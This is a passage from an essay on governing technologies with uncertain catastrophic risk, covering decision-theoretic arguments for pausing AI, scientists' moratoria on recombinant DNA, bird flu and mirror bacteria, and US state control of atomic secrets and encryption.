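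Narayanan and Kapoor say that even a 1 per cent risk to billions of lives would have drastic implications, including spending far more on prevention and considering a halt to AI development. Their main objection is that such estimates are guesses, but that would apply equally to an estimate of 30 per cent. The comparison to Pascal's wager matters only if the true probability is tiny, and if forecasts are as unreliable as Narayanan and Kapoor say, they cannot know that it is.

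### The value of waiting

A government that cannot estimate a risk today may be able to do so next year. Suppose a one-year restriction costs 0.2 and shows whether AI is dangerous, after which the government either permits it or imposes the permanent restriction from the earlier example. If AI proves dangerous, the permanent restriction costs 1 and leaves half the danger, for an expected loss of 501. The expected losses are:

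- permit now: 1,000p
- restrict permanently now: 1 + 500p
- restrict for a year, then decide: 0.2 + 501p

At a probability of 0.1 per cent, permitting AI now has an expected loss of 1, restricting it permanently 1.5, and waiting about 0.7, so the temporary restriction is worthwhile but the permanent one is not. Waiting has the lowest expected loss at any probability from about 0.04 to 80 per cent. People who disagree widely about the danger could therefore all agree to wait, if they accepted the other assumptions.

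Those assumptions are hard to meet. If the government learns nothing during the year, the pause adds 0.2 to the losses and brings no benefit. Some evidence about AI comes from building and using it, so a restriction that also stopped research might lose much of its value. The government would probably learn more if it restricted public release but let independent researchers study the model. The power to restrict also has to end on time. If abuse adds the same expected loss of 1, the lowest probability at which waiting beats permission rises from 0.04 to about 0.24 per cent.

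Until 2023, guidance for US regulators told them to consider deferring a decision when data were lacking, but warned that delay has costs. Sunstein notes that the lack of information that makes delay attractive also makes the costs of delay hard to calculate.

A company that holds back an AI model for a year can still release it later, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. This asymmetry favours a delay before an irreversible step. But delay can also cause irreversible losses. A patient may die waiting for a treatment that the delay holds up, and a country that pauses alone may lose a lead over its rivals that it never regains. Society survives the patient's death and can correct its policy, which it could not do after an extinction. That difference matters when extinction is the alternative, but it would be callous to call the delay reversible without acknowledging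 that it is irreversible for those who die waiting.

Delaying a restriction can be irreversible too. If better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power that a dangerous system needs, a government that waits for more evidence may end up with too many people to supervise. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives a political reason to distrust delay, which is that officials tend to put off precautions whose costs are immediate and whose benefits are distant. Companies, on the other hand, complain that cautious officials may keep extending temporary restrictions. A government can reduce both dangers by stating beforehand what it expects to learn during a pause, and what it will do if it learns nothing.

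### One person's rule and other people's lives

People who agree on every probability can still reasonably choose differently. Buchak describes someone choosing between law school, where success is nearly certain, and music school, where success would be far more satisfying but is unlikely. Under standard theory, this person should maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Buchak thinks people may also give extra weight to the worse outcomes, and that a wide range of attitudes to risk is reasonable. In one of her examples, a cautious person gives the worst 1 per cent of outcomes 2.5 per cent of the weight.

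If we leave out abuse, the cautious person's weights lower the threshold for restricting AI from 0.2 per cent to about 0.08 per cent. If everyone agreed that the chance of catastrophe was 0.1 per cent, the cautious person would restrict AI and someone neutral about risk would permit it, and neither would have made a mistake. So proving that a rule is rational for the person who adopts it is not enough to justify imposing it on somebody else.

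Under Buchak's Risk Principle, someone choosing on another person's behalf should assume the most cautious attitude to risk that is still reasonable, unless they know the person's own attitude. For example, a carpool driver who finds that the rear seat belts are broken may stop to mend them and arrive late without asking the passengers, but needs their permission to drive them without belts. Buchak rejects maximin as unreasonably cautious because it gives no weight to good outcomes.

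She uses the principle to defend cautious climate policy, since we cannot ask future people what risks they would accept. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, disputes that conclusion. He also examines the claim that such caution weakens the case for preventing extinction, because human survival carries the risk of terrible futures. The Risk Principle is also harder to apply to people now alive, because it requires us to respect attitudes we know, and theirs conflict. Many have told pollsters that they want AI restricted, while others would rather take the gamble.

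Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, identifies the case in which overriding people is hardest to defend. In this case, everyone affected has the same evidence as the decision-maker, is fully rational, and prefers the same policy. If they all prefer a gamble, a government that forbids it out of greater caution treats them paternalistically. Some people would accept such interference if those affected were misinformed, but here they are not. People affected by AI meet none of these conditions. They disagree about both the evidence and the policy, so a regulator who overrides some of them may be acting for the others.

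A government that returns to expected value still imposes an attitude to risk. Thoma (2024), in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions*, points out that health authorities which rank treatments by their average benefit impose risk neutrality on patients who may not share it. Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, starts from two natural requirements: a society should become more cautious when its members do, and it should prefer a gamble when they all prefer it. Hayashi proves that, once we fix how people rank outcomes that are certain, society can meet both requirements only if its ranking of gambles is identical to one individual's, so one person's attitude to risk has to prevail unless we give up a requirement.

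The same is true if the government does nothing. A developer who releases a dangerous model imposes on other people a rule that may be rational for a bold investor but that they never chose. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that we may sometimes take a riskier option for another person than expected value would recommend, but only with a justification that person can accept. A developer could hardly offer one to people who share the danger and receive few of the benefits. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* also addresses how to choose for people with different attitudes to risk, starting from the complaints that each of them could make.

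On this view, a decision rule cannot justify coercion by itself, but it can support a restriction justified on other grounds, such as protecting people who have not consented to the danger. The people endangered have a stronger complaint than those who lose by the restriction if a catastrophe is credible and the restriction is short and would probably work. A permanent halt is harder to defend to those who lose by it, even if a very cautious person would choose it. The driver in Buchak's example may make her passengers late, but it doesn't follow that she may cancel the journey. People who lose by a restriction also have a weaker complaint if others share their losses. *Precaution and fairness* proposes dividing the costs of precautions according to desert, rights and ability to pay. On that approach, a government that withheld a medical AI tool to protect everyone might have to help pay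 for the treatment of patients who would have used it.

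## Moratoria by scientists on recombinant DNA, bird flu and mirror life

Biologists restrained their own research on recombinant DNA in 1974, bird flu in 2012 and mirror-image bacteria in 2024, before anyone had shown that it would do harm and without a reliable estimate of how likely harm was. These cases help show when a pause produces useful evidence, and what happens when the people who call for it also decide how it ends.

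### The pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, learned of the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and telephoned Berg to object. Most laboratories used *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and Pollack worried that if tumour genes got into it, laboratory workers might carry them home. Berg put off the work because he could not say with certainty that he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

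By the summer of 1973 other scientists had put recombinant DNA into *E. coli*, so Berg's own restraint was no longer enough. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues, writing for a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, asked scientists throughout the world to defer experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), they admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place. They also planned for the pause to end, asking for a research programme to evaluate the hazards and an international meeting early the next year.

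The signatories had no power over anyone else. Some of them, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, were asking for limits on a technique they had pioneered, which made the request more credible. But Cohen and Boyer were not disinterested, as they later received the first biotechnology patent for their work, according to *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024). The National Library of Medicine reports that scientists universally observed the moratorium. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) more carefully says they did as far as anyone can know.

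### Asilomar and the federal guidelines

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume under safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each to a level of containment, from laboratory coats and a ban on eating to airlocks and compulsory showers. Berg and his colleagues wanted to defer a few experiments that they thought no existing laboratory could contain, such as copying genes from highly dangerous pathogens.

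The "Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules" acknowledged that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first" and called its classification of experiments provisional. Scientists could use the classification without agreeing on the probability of an epidemic. They needed to know only what kind of DNA an experiment used and what that DNA might enable a microbe to do.

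Participants at the meeting also encouraged scientists to reduce the danger, for example by weakening laboratory bacteria so that they would die outside the lab. Later rules for some experiments required strains in which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive in the environment.

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned these principles into guidelines. Scientists who ignored them risked losing their grants. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency should not regulate research it also funded. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the work between 1976 and 1979, but none became law, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, preferred guidelines because he could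 revise them more easily than Congress could amend a law.

Revising the guidelines still took until December 1978. The new version eased the rules for *E. coli* from January 1979, after experiments with it had caused no harm.

The restrictions delayed research and, in one case, increased the danger they were meant to reduce. The biologist Walter Gilbert took his team to a British germ-warfare establishment because it had a laboratory secure enough for an attempt to make human insulin in bacteria. They worked there for a month and failed, he says in the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*. At the University of California in San Francisco, Axel Ullrich and his colleagues copied the rat insulin gene in 1977 using a carrier that NIH had provisionally approved but not yet certified. Cook-Deegan recounts in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*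 that they destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier that was technically inferior and less safe. Overall, the restrictions probably set the field back by no more than two or three years, and diabetics already had insulin from animals.

Some of the scientists came to regret the affair. Berg complained in 1977 that it had become "nightmarish and disastrous" for him and many colleagues, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", the magazine Distillations reports. Berg was complaining mainly about the political fight that followed the pause, and he later thought that early caution had helped the technology succeed.

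### The Cambridge review board

Part of that fight took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a special laboratory for the research. After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5–4 in July 1976 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments in the two highest containment classes, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended it.

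The council also asked for a review board. James Sullivan, the city manager, explained in his letter for the City of Cambridge (1976) why he had rejected a panel of scientists. The issue had reached the city because scientists disagreed about the hazards, he wrote, and it would be very hard to find knowledgeable scientists without preconceived views. He also saw a problem in letting people with an interest in the experiments control them. He instead chose eight residents, including two doctors, a nurse, a structural engineer, a businessman who had been mayor, and a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board. The review board could hire scientific consultants and ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for reports.

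The board gave its verdict in January 1977. Mayor Alfred Vellucci wanted to extend the moratorium by 90 days but got 30, as Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually*. On 7 February the council voted 9–0 for the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), which allowed the research under the federal guidelines, with some stricter conditions. Laboratories in the second-highest class had to use weakened bacteria, check whether new organisms resisted common antibiotics, and try to monitor whether microbes had survived in workers' intestines. The city banned more hazardous research. It could fine violators $200 a day and close their laboratories.

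The council had an authority that Berg's committee lacked, because residents had elected it and could replace it. The citizens' board also weakens the claim that only specialists can handle such questions. The council had split 5–4 on the moratorium, but it accepted the board's rules unanimously. This counts against the possible objection that the board added little because its rules were close to those of NIH.

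Fredrickson similarly feared that the lay people whom the health secretary added to the NIH advisory committee in 1978 could not fully assess the technology, but he later decided that they had helped to calm the dispute. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* credits Cambridge's policies with helping to make the city a global centre of biotechnology. Harvard and MIT surely contributed more, but local control evidently did not drive the industry away.

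### What the scientists left out

Critics of Asilomar object less to the safety rules than to the scientists' control over which questions were discussed. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argue in *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the participants narrowed the subject to the risks they knew best and expected everyone else to defer to their judgment. The organisers kept ethics and biosecurity off the agenda. The participants did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms because they felt unable to assess or manage the risks. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

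Jasanoff and her colleagues see the long conflict over genetically modified crops as the public reopening the questions that Asilomar had excluded. Hurlbut (2025) adds in *Taking responsibility* that this kind of self-regulation may protect scientists' autonomy for a while but has produced "reactive distrust".

Berg answered that the meeting succeeded because its narrow agenda kept participants to plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. He has a point, since it is hard to imagine 150 people settling laboratory safety, patents, biological warfare and the ethics of changing human genes in four days. But showing how to keep microbes in a laboratory did not entitle the scientists or their successors to treat the other questions as closed. We also cannot tell whether a wider meeting would have prevented the conflict over crops, which also concerned trade and the power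 of large companies.

Even some of the original organisers came to doubt the Asilomar model. According to Blue and Hogan, participants at a meeting in 2000, twenty-five years after Asilomar, concluded that the model no longer suited biotechnology because opinion had become polarised and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves.

### Bird flu

The bird flu dispute began over publication. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on how the H5N1 virus might become able to spread between mammals. The virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, although nobody knew how many mild cases doctors had missed. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended publishing the general findings without the details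 that would let others repeat the work. The board could not compel the journals to comply, but they held the papers back.

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they extended to about a year. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February, most of them flu specialists, favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. In March the American board considered revised manuscripts and reversed its advice, voting 18–0 for Kawaoka's paper and 12–6 for Fouchier's. The revisions had clarified the results, and members had heard more about how the findings might help people watching for dangerous strains. Nobody had found a workable way to give the details only to those who needed them. Both papers appeared in full that year.

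Six board members voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, though they had read it and attended the same meeting as those who voted in favour. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that the meeting's organisers had designed the agenda to produce the result. The decision was also permanent, since a journal cannot take back a method that scientists everywhere have read. The public had little part in either decision, though an epidemic would have endangered people far beyond the United States.

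The US government later intervened more directly. In October 2014, after safety lapses with anthrax, bird flu and smallpox in federal laboratories, it paused new funding for certain gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause covered work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Officials could only ask privately funded researchers to stop. Some scientists complained that the pause had halted useful work on vaccines and surveillance, and NIH exempted several projects. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began to review the riskiest proposals before funding them. Critics objected that the department did not publish the reviewers' names or their deliberations.

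In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and to suspend funding elsewhere until a new policy was in place. He gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 rules. The deadline passed that September without a new policy, leaving the suspension with no fixed end. The 1974 pause also lasted until rules were written, but the people who wanted to resume work drafted those rules themselves.

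Nobody has traced an outbreak to the 2012 papers, and it is almost as hard to identify one they helped prevent. The evidence since then has therefore not settled whether the board was right the first time or the second.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things have a handedness, like gloves. Natural proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would be made of the reversed versions. Nobody has built one, and in 2024 specialists thought it was at least a decade away.

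In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria. They feared that immune systems would fail to recognise the bacteria, which might then infect people, animals and plants with little to stop them. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) describes their call as a warning of an existential risk. Some of the signatories had once hoped to build mirror cells themselves. In slides on the US National Academies website, the group argues that nobody should fund or conduct research that aims to create mirror life or its key enabling technologies. They accept that drugs might protect some people, but they see no plausible way to protect ecosystems, or to contain the bacteria if someone deliberately misused them. At Asilomar, by contrast, most participants thought that most experiments would be acceptable in a good enough laboratory.

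Other scientists have doubts. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) quoted Dr Perrin, an immunologist who thought the warning included too little about the immune system's capacity to respond and the many drugs that might help. Ruslan Medzhitov, a Yale immunologist who helped give the warning, replied that everyone needed to agree on how to proceed because an escape could devastate the entire world. He explained why the stakes are high but didn't address Perrin's point about how likely the harm is.

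Since then, most of the argument has been about how much research to restrict. Scientists met in Paris in June 2025, and in Manchester and at the National Academies that September. Just before the Manchester meeting, as *Mirror Life* (2025) noted, *Nature* published a commentary by the biochemist Ting Zhu on whether research on mirror-image molecular biology should stop. Such research may have medical uses, since mirror proteins seem to last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune responses, according to BBC Science Focus. The same properties would be alarming in a bacterium. A ban on whole mirror cells would sacrifice little at present, but extending it to individual mirror molecules could deprive patients of valuable treatments.

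UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and two funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have said they will not pay for work towards mirror organisms, ECOticias reports. After consulting experts from universities, international organisations, think tanks and industry, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders as steps towards regulation. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing. So far the restraints are recommendations and promises, and most of the people who would share the danger have had no say in them.

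### What made restraint easier or harder

In 1974 few laboratories could do recombinant DNA experiments, and their leaders knew one another. A letter in *Science* reached nearly everyone who needed to see it, and scientists would probably have found out if a colleague ignored it. A moratorium on mirror life has a similar advantage for now, because building a mirror cell would require a large and unusual effort. It will lose that advantage as the tools improve.

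Public funding gave NIH a way to enforce its guidelines without a law, but this works only while researchers need the money. Cook-Deegan describes how the United States effectively stopped federal funding for research on in vitro fertilisation around 1980. Private clinics continued the work, and the government lost its most direct way to influence them. A government that refuses to fund dangerous research may therefore know less about it. Frontier AI companies pay for most of their own work, so withholding grants would hardly restrain them.

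The wording of a restriction affects how easily officials can lift it. Cook-Deegan, writing in the 1990s about inherited changes to human genes, contrasts the NIH committee, which would not "at present" consider proposals, with Germany, which made such changes a crime. The committee could reverse its position by announcing a new policy, while Germany's parliament would have to amend the law. He also warns that some so-called moratoria are bans that their supporters would rather not call bans. The proposal on mirror bacteria seems closer to a ban, since its supporters don't name a test after which scientists could go ahead. That may be the right policy, but they should defend it as a permanent one.

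The pause on recombinant DNA lasted only months partly because safe experiments could answer some of the questions behind it. Scientists could measure how long weakened bacteria survived and then relax the rules step by step. With mirror life, researchers can study how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, but they would need a living mirror bacterium to learn how one spreads. A ban may therefore prevent them from ever getting the most important evidence.

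Blue and Hogan compare Asilomar with a later attempt to restrain AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had held its own meeting at Asilomar in 2017, called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Berg's group could begin by halting their own experiments, but the institute was not training such models, and the leading companies carried on.

### Disasters that did not happen

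No one doing recombinant DNA research accidentally produced a new epidemic pathogen in its first three decades, according to the National Library of Medicine. This record doesn't prove that the moratorium was silly, as Watson could argue, or that caution worked, as its supporters could. If a restriction prevents every accident, there will be no accidents whether the research is deadly or harmless.

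The years after officials relax a restriction are more informative. Suppose that freer research had a one in ten chance of causing a disaster each year. The chance of thirty years without one would be 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4 per cent, so thirty quiet years would be strong evidence that the danger was smaller. But if the annual chance were one in a thousand, the chance of thirty quiet years would be about 97 per cent. A good record can therefore rule out a high annual risk but provides almost no evidence about a low one. For recombinant DNA, the record is mostly evidence about routine work with *E. coli*, because the most hazardous experiments stayed under strict containment.

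Later evidence also can't settle whether people decided well at the time. The scientists of 1974 didn't know whether tumour genes could spread through gut bacteria. They paused their work and arranged to find out, and the pause was short and moderately disruptive. That was reasonable even though the danger proved small, just as buying fire insurance is reasonable even if the house never burns down. It would have been much less reasonable to keep the original rules for thirty years because nothing had gone wrong under them.

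People may disagree about whether research caused a disaster. US intelligence agencies have disagreed about whether the Covid-19 pandemic began with a laboratory accident. If it did, research on viruses has already contributed to millions of deaths. But before concluding that the American funding pause should have lasted longer, we would still need to know what work the laboratory was doing and whether the pause could have stopped it.

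## State control of atomic energy and cryptography

The US government controlled atomic energy by law, whereas Berg's committee could only ask other scientists to stop. A 1946 law gave the government ownership of the country's plutonium and enriched uranium, and made it a crime to share a whole class of knowledge to the country's disadvantage. The government later tried to control cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret, by treating strong encryption as a weapon. In both fields, a small group of technical and security officials decided what other people could publish or sell, often on evidence they would not show to outsiders.

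### The failure of international control

Some officials knew from the start that secrecy would not work for long. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran America's wartime research, predicted that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They thought that after that, only international agreements could make anyone safe. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

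In March 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an international authority that would run the mines and plants from which a country could make a bomb, and leave safer work to others. Five consultants to the State Department wrote the report, which is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report after the official who oversaw it and the consultants' chairman. As Los Alamos National Laboratory explains, the consultants thought an authority that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise a new threat, so they wanted it to be among the leaders in the field.

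Oppenheimer and the other consultants admitted that knowledge was part of the American monopoly and that sharing any of it could speed up a rival's bomb. They expected the finished system to protect well against surprise attack. But they warned, in the passage on the transition reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, that countries would need considerable time to adopt the plan and more time to carry it out.

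On 14 June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations as "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Carnegie Endowment, *The Quick and the Dead*, 2005). He had added penalties that no country could veto. The United States would begin destroying its bombs once the control system was fully working. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the Soviet Union wanted those bombs destroyed first and objected to international control of its own facilities.

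Either order left one side exposed. If the Soviet Union opened its plants first, it would have to trust a rival that still had the only bombs. If the United States disarmed first, it would have no bombs if inspectors later found a secret Soviet project. Baruch's penalties probably made agreement harder, but a milder plan probably would have failed too. Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll within six weeks of Baruch's speech.

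### Secret from the moment of discovery

The U.S. Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* while the talks were still going on. In the act, Congress admitted that nobody could yet determine how civilian uses of atomic energy would affect society, and that it would have to revise the law from time to time. It gave control to an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The Commission came to own all fissionable material in the country and nearly all the plants that made it.

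The Act also created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except whatever the Commission decided was safe to publish. Normally a document becomes secret when an official classifies it, but restricted data was secret as soon as it existed, or "born secret", as people later put it. Read literally, the definition could bar a physicist from publishing an idea she had developed alone from library books. Someone who passed on restricted data with reason to believe it would help a foreign nation could go to prison for ten years. If they intended to injure the United States, a jury could recommend death.

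The Act put some limits on state control. Congress told the Commission to encourage the free exchange of ideas that science needs, and to give researchers fissionable material in amounts too small for a bomb. It also required the government to compensate owners whose material or patents it took. A later law, the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, requires officials to keep reviewing what they can release. But the information stays secret until an official declassifies it, which reverses the presumption in favour of liberty that Gaus and others defend.

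The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred the United States from exchanging information with other nations, even about industrial uses of atomic energy, until Congress declared that international safeguards were working. This cut off Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first atomic bombs, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

Under the Act, the FBI had to report on the "character, associations, and loyalty" of anyone who would have access to restricted data. In December 1953 the Commission suspended the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first bombs. The charges included his past ties to communists, most of which officials had known about when they cleared him in 1947. They also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. In 1949 he had chaired the panel of scientists that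 advised the Commission against a crash programme to build it.

A three-member board heard the case in private in April and May 1954. The government's lawyer could use classified documents that Oppenheimer's lawyers were not cleared to read, and the FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with those lawyers. The board found him loyal but voted two to one to recommend against restoring his clearance. The Commission agreed by four to one, a day before the clearance would have expired. The Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had quarrelled with Oppenheimer over nuclear policy for years.

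In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the Commission had broken its own rules.

Officials used this system to remove an expert whose advice they disliked, so it would be misleading to call it rule by experts. Once he lost his access, he could no longer examine the evidence behind the policy he had questioned. Other scientists who needed a clearance for their work had a reason to keep similar doubts to themselves.

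### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. The government asked for an injunction, and Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted it in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979).

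Warren relied on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but that mistake could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing it might open the way to a nuclear war, which could not be undone. This argument from irreversibility has an obvious weakness here, because Warren compared the worst result of each choice without estimating how much the article would change the chance of war. He thought it was probably not a "do-it yourself" guide, because a hydrogen bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry and a team of resourceful scientists. He feared that it might help a medium-sized country avoid blind alleys and get its bomb sooner. That was worth worrying about, but it was a much smaller danger than the "thermonuclear annihilation" he weighed against press freedom.

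The physicist Hans Bethe swore for the government that the article described essential features of the bomb that had never appeared in public, but the magazine had impressive experts too. Warren declined to appoint his own panel because he thought it would only add to the opinions on both sides, and he remarked that wise and patriotic people could disagree about the case. So he was restraining publication under something close to deep uncertainty.

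Meanwhile the secret was getting out. An investigator for the American Civil Liberties Union found technical reports on hydrogen bombs in a library at Los Alamos that was open to the public. The government reclassified the reports and closed the library, EBSCO recounts. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, he replied with a classified opinion that the magazine was never allowed to read, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. Physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources for the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. After another letter about the bomb was published, the government gave up, and an appeals court vacated the injunction. It had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*.

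Unlike Oppenheimer, the magazine had an independent judge, and it got a hearing in less than three weeks. But a right to challenge a decision is much less useful if the challenger may not read the reasons for it. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with Morland's help, but a government that had done so would probably not disclose it.

### Secrets that protected officials

In January 1994 President Clinton appointed fourteen private citizens, nearly all of them experts in fields such as medicine, law and history, to investigate radiation experiments on people. In its 1995 *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report*, their Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments counted nearly 4,000 experiments that the federal government had sponsored between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive tracers and probably harmed nobody. In others, doctors injected plutonium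 into hospital patients who did not know what they were getting.

The plutonium injections show how officials used secrecy. In December 1946 a medical official recommended releasing a report on two of the patients because it contained nothing the rules protected. The new Commission refused. *The AEC's Reaction*, by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, quotes a declassification officer who feared "a devastating lawsuit" and a very poor effect on the public. Later in 1947 the heads of two scientific divisions at a government laboratory also said that release would not harm the national interest, but the Commission again refused. That year its general manager wrote rules that required patients' consent and some hope that they would benefit. The Commission then used those rules to decide which old experiments to reveal, so the ones that had broken them stayed secret. A fuller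 report on the injections, completed in 1950, became the basis for safety procedures for plutonium workers, but the public could not obtain it until 1971.

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments concluded in *National Security and Governmental Prestige* that officials had publicly promised to limit secrecy to national security, while privately citing bad publicity and legal liability as reasons for it. The committee accepted that some secrecy had been justified in many cases. But officials with good reasons for secrecy rarely planned for when those reasons would no longer apply, and information that was born secret often stayed secret.

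The worst harm the committee described was to uranium miners, whom government researchers studied while the men breathed radon at levels far above those known to be hazardous. The government did not make the mines install ventilation and did not adequately warn the miners, and at least several hundred died of lung cancer. Its neglect of a smaller but certain harm to the people who supplied its uranium is a reason for caution about giving the state control of a technology because of a possible catastrophe.

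AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's view that the secrecy and later lack of honesty had probably done more damage than the radiation. That can't be true of the miners, but it is plausible for most of the others involved, who suffered little or no physical harm and learned decades later that their government had deceived them.

### Why nuclear weapons spread slowly

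The outcome that mattered most was much better than people expected, even though the record so far looks bad for control. In 1963 President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. South Africa built a few and dismantled them, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

Keeping the science secret seems to explain little of this. With the help of spies, the Soviet Union got its bomb roughly when Bush and Conant had predicted. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimated that it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without them, so perfect secrecy would have delayed the Soviet bomb by two or three years. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no access to nuclear secrets to design a bomb from published sources. They produced a credible design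 in about three years.

They could not have built the bomb because they had no plutonium. The easy bomb in Bostrom's thought experiment did not need any. Governments can find the large plants that produce plutonium, and inspectors can count what goes in and out. Only five countries had a hydrogen bomb after 26 years, and Warren took this as evidence that the secret was hard to get. But it fits just as well with the explanation he had given a page earlier, that few countries had the industry to make one.

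Control of materials probably did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, especially after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. It is hard to say how much, because governments also had other reasons to abstain. Japan and Germany could have built bombs decades ago but had American protection and strong political reasons not to. Some other governments decided that a bomb would cost too much or frighten their neighbours into building one. North Korea joined the treaty, then left it and built a bomb. Kennedy's number may therefore have been a bad forecast, or a good warning that governments acted on. The treaty is evidence for the second reading, but we can't know how many countries would have built bombs without it.

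Some control was still possible after the Baruch plan failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved much less than Baruch wanted, since it left the existing nuclear powers with their weapons, but it did not need a world authority that owned every uranium mine.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, governments were its main users. Then academics published methods that anyone with a computer could use, and American intelligence and law-enforcement agencies faced the prospect of intercepting messages they couldn't read.

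American law classified strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. In practice, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had great influence over who got one. During the 1990s, companies could easily export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits. By 1995, a group of ordinary computers could search the about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys in days. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys. Americans could still use strong encryption within the country, but companies that didn't want to maintain two versions had a reason to sell the weak one to everybody.

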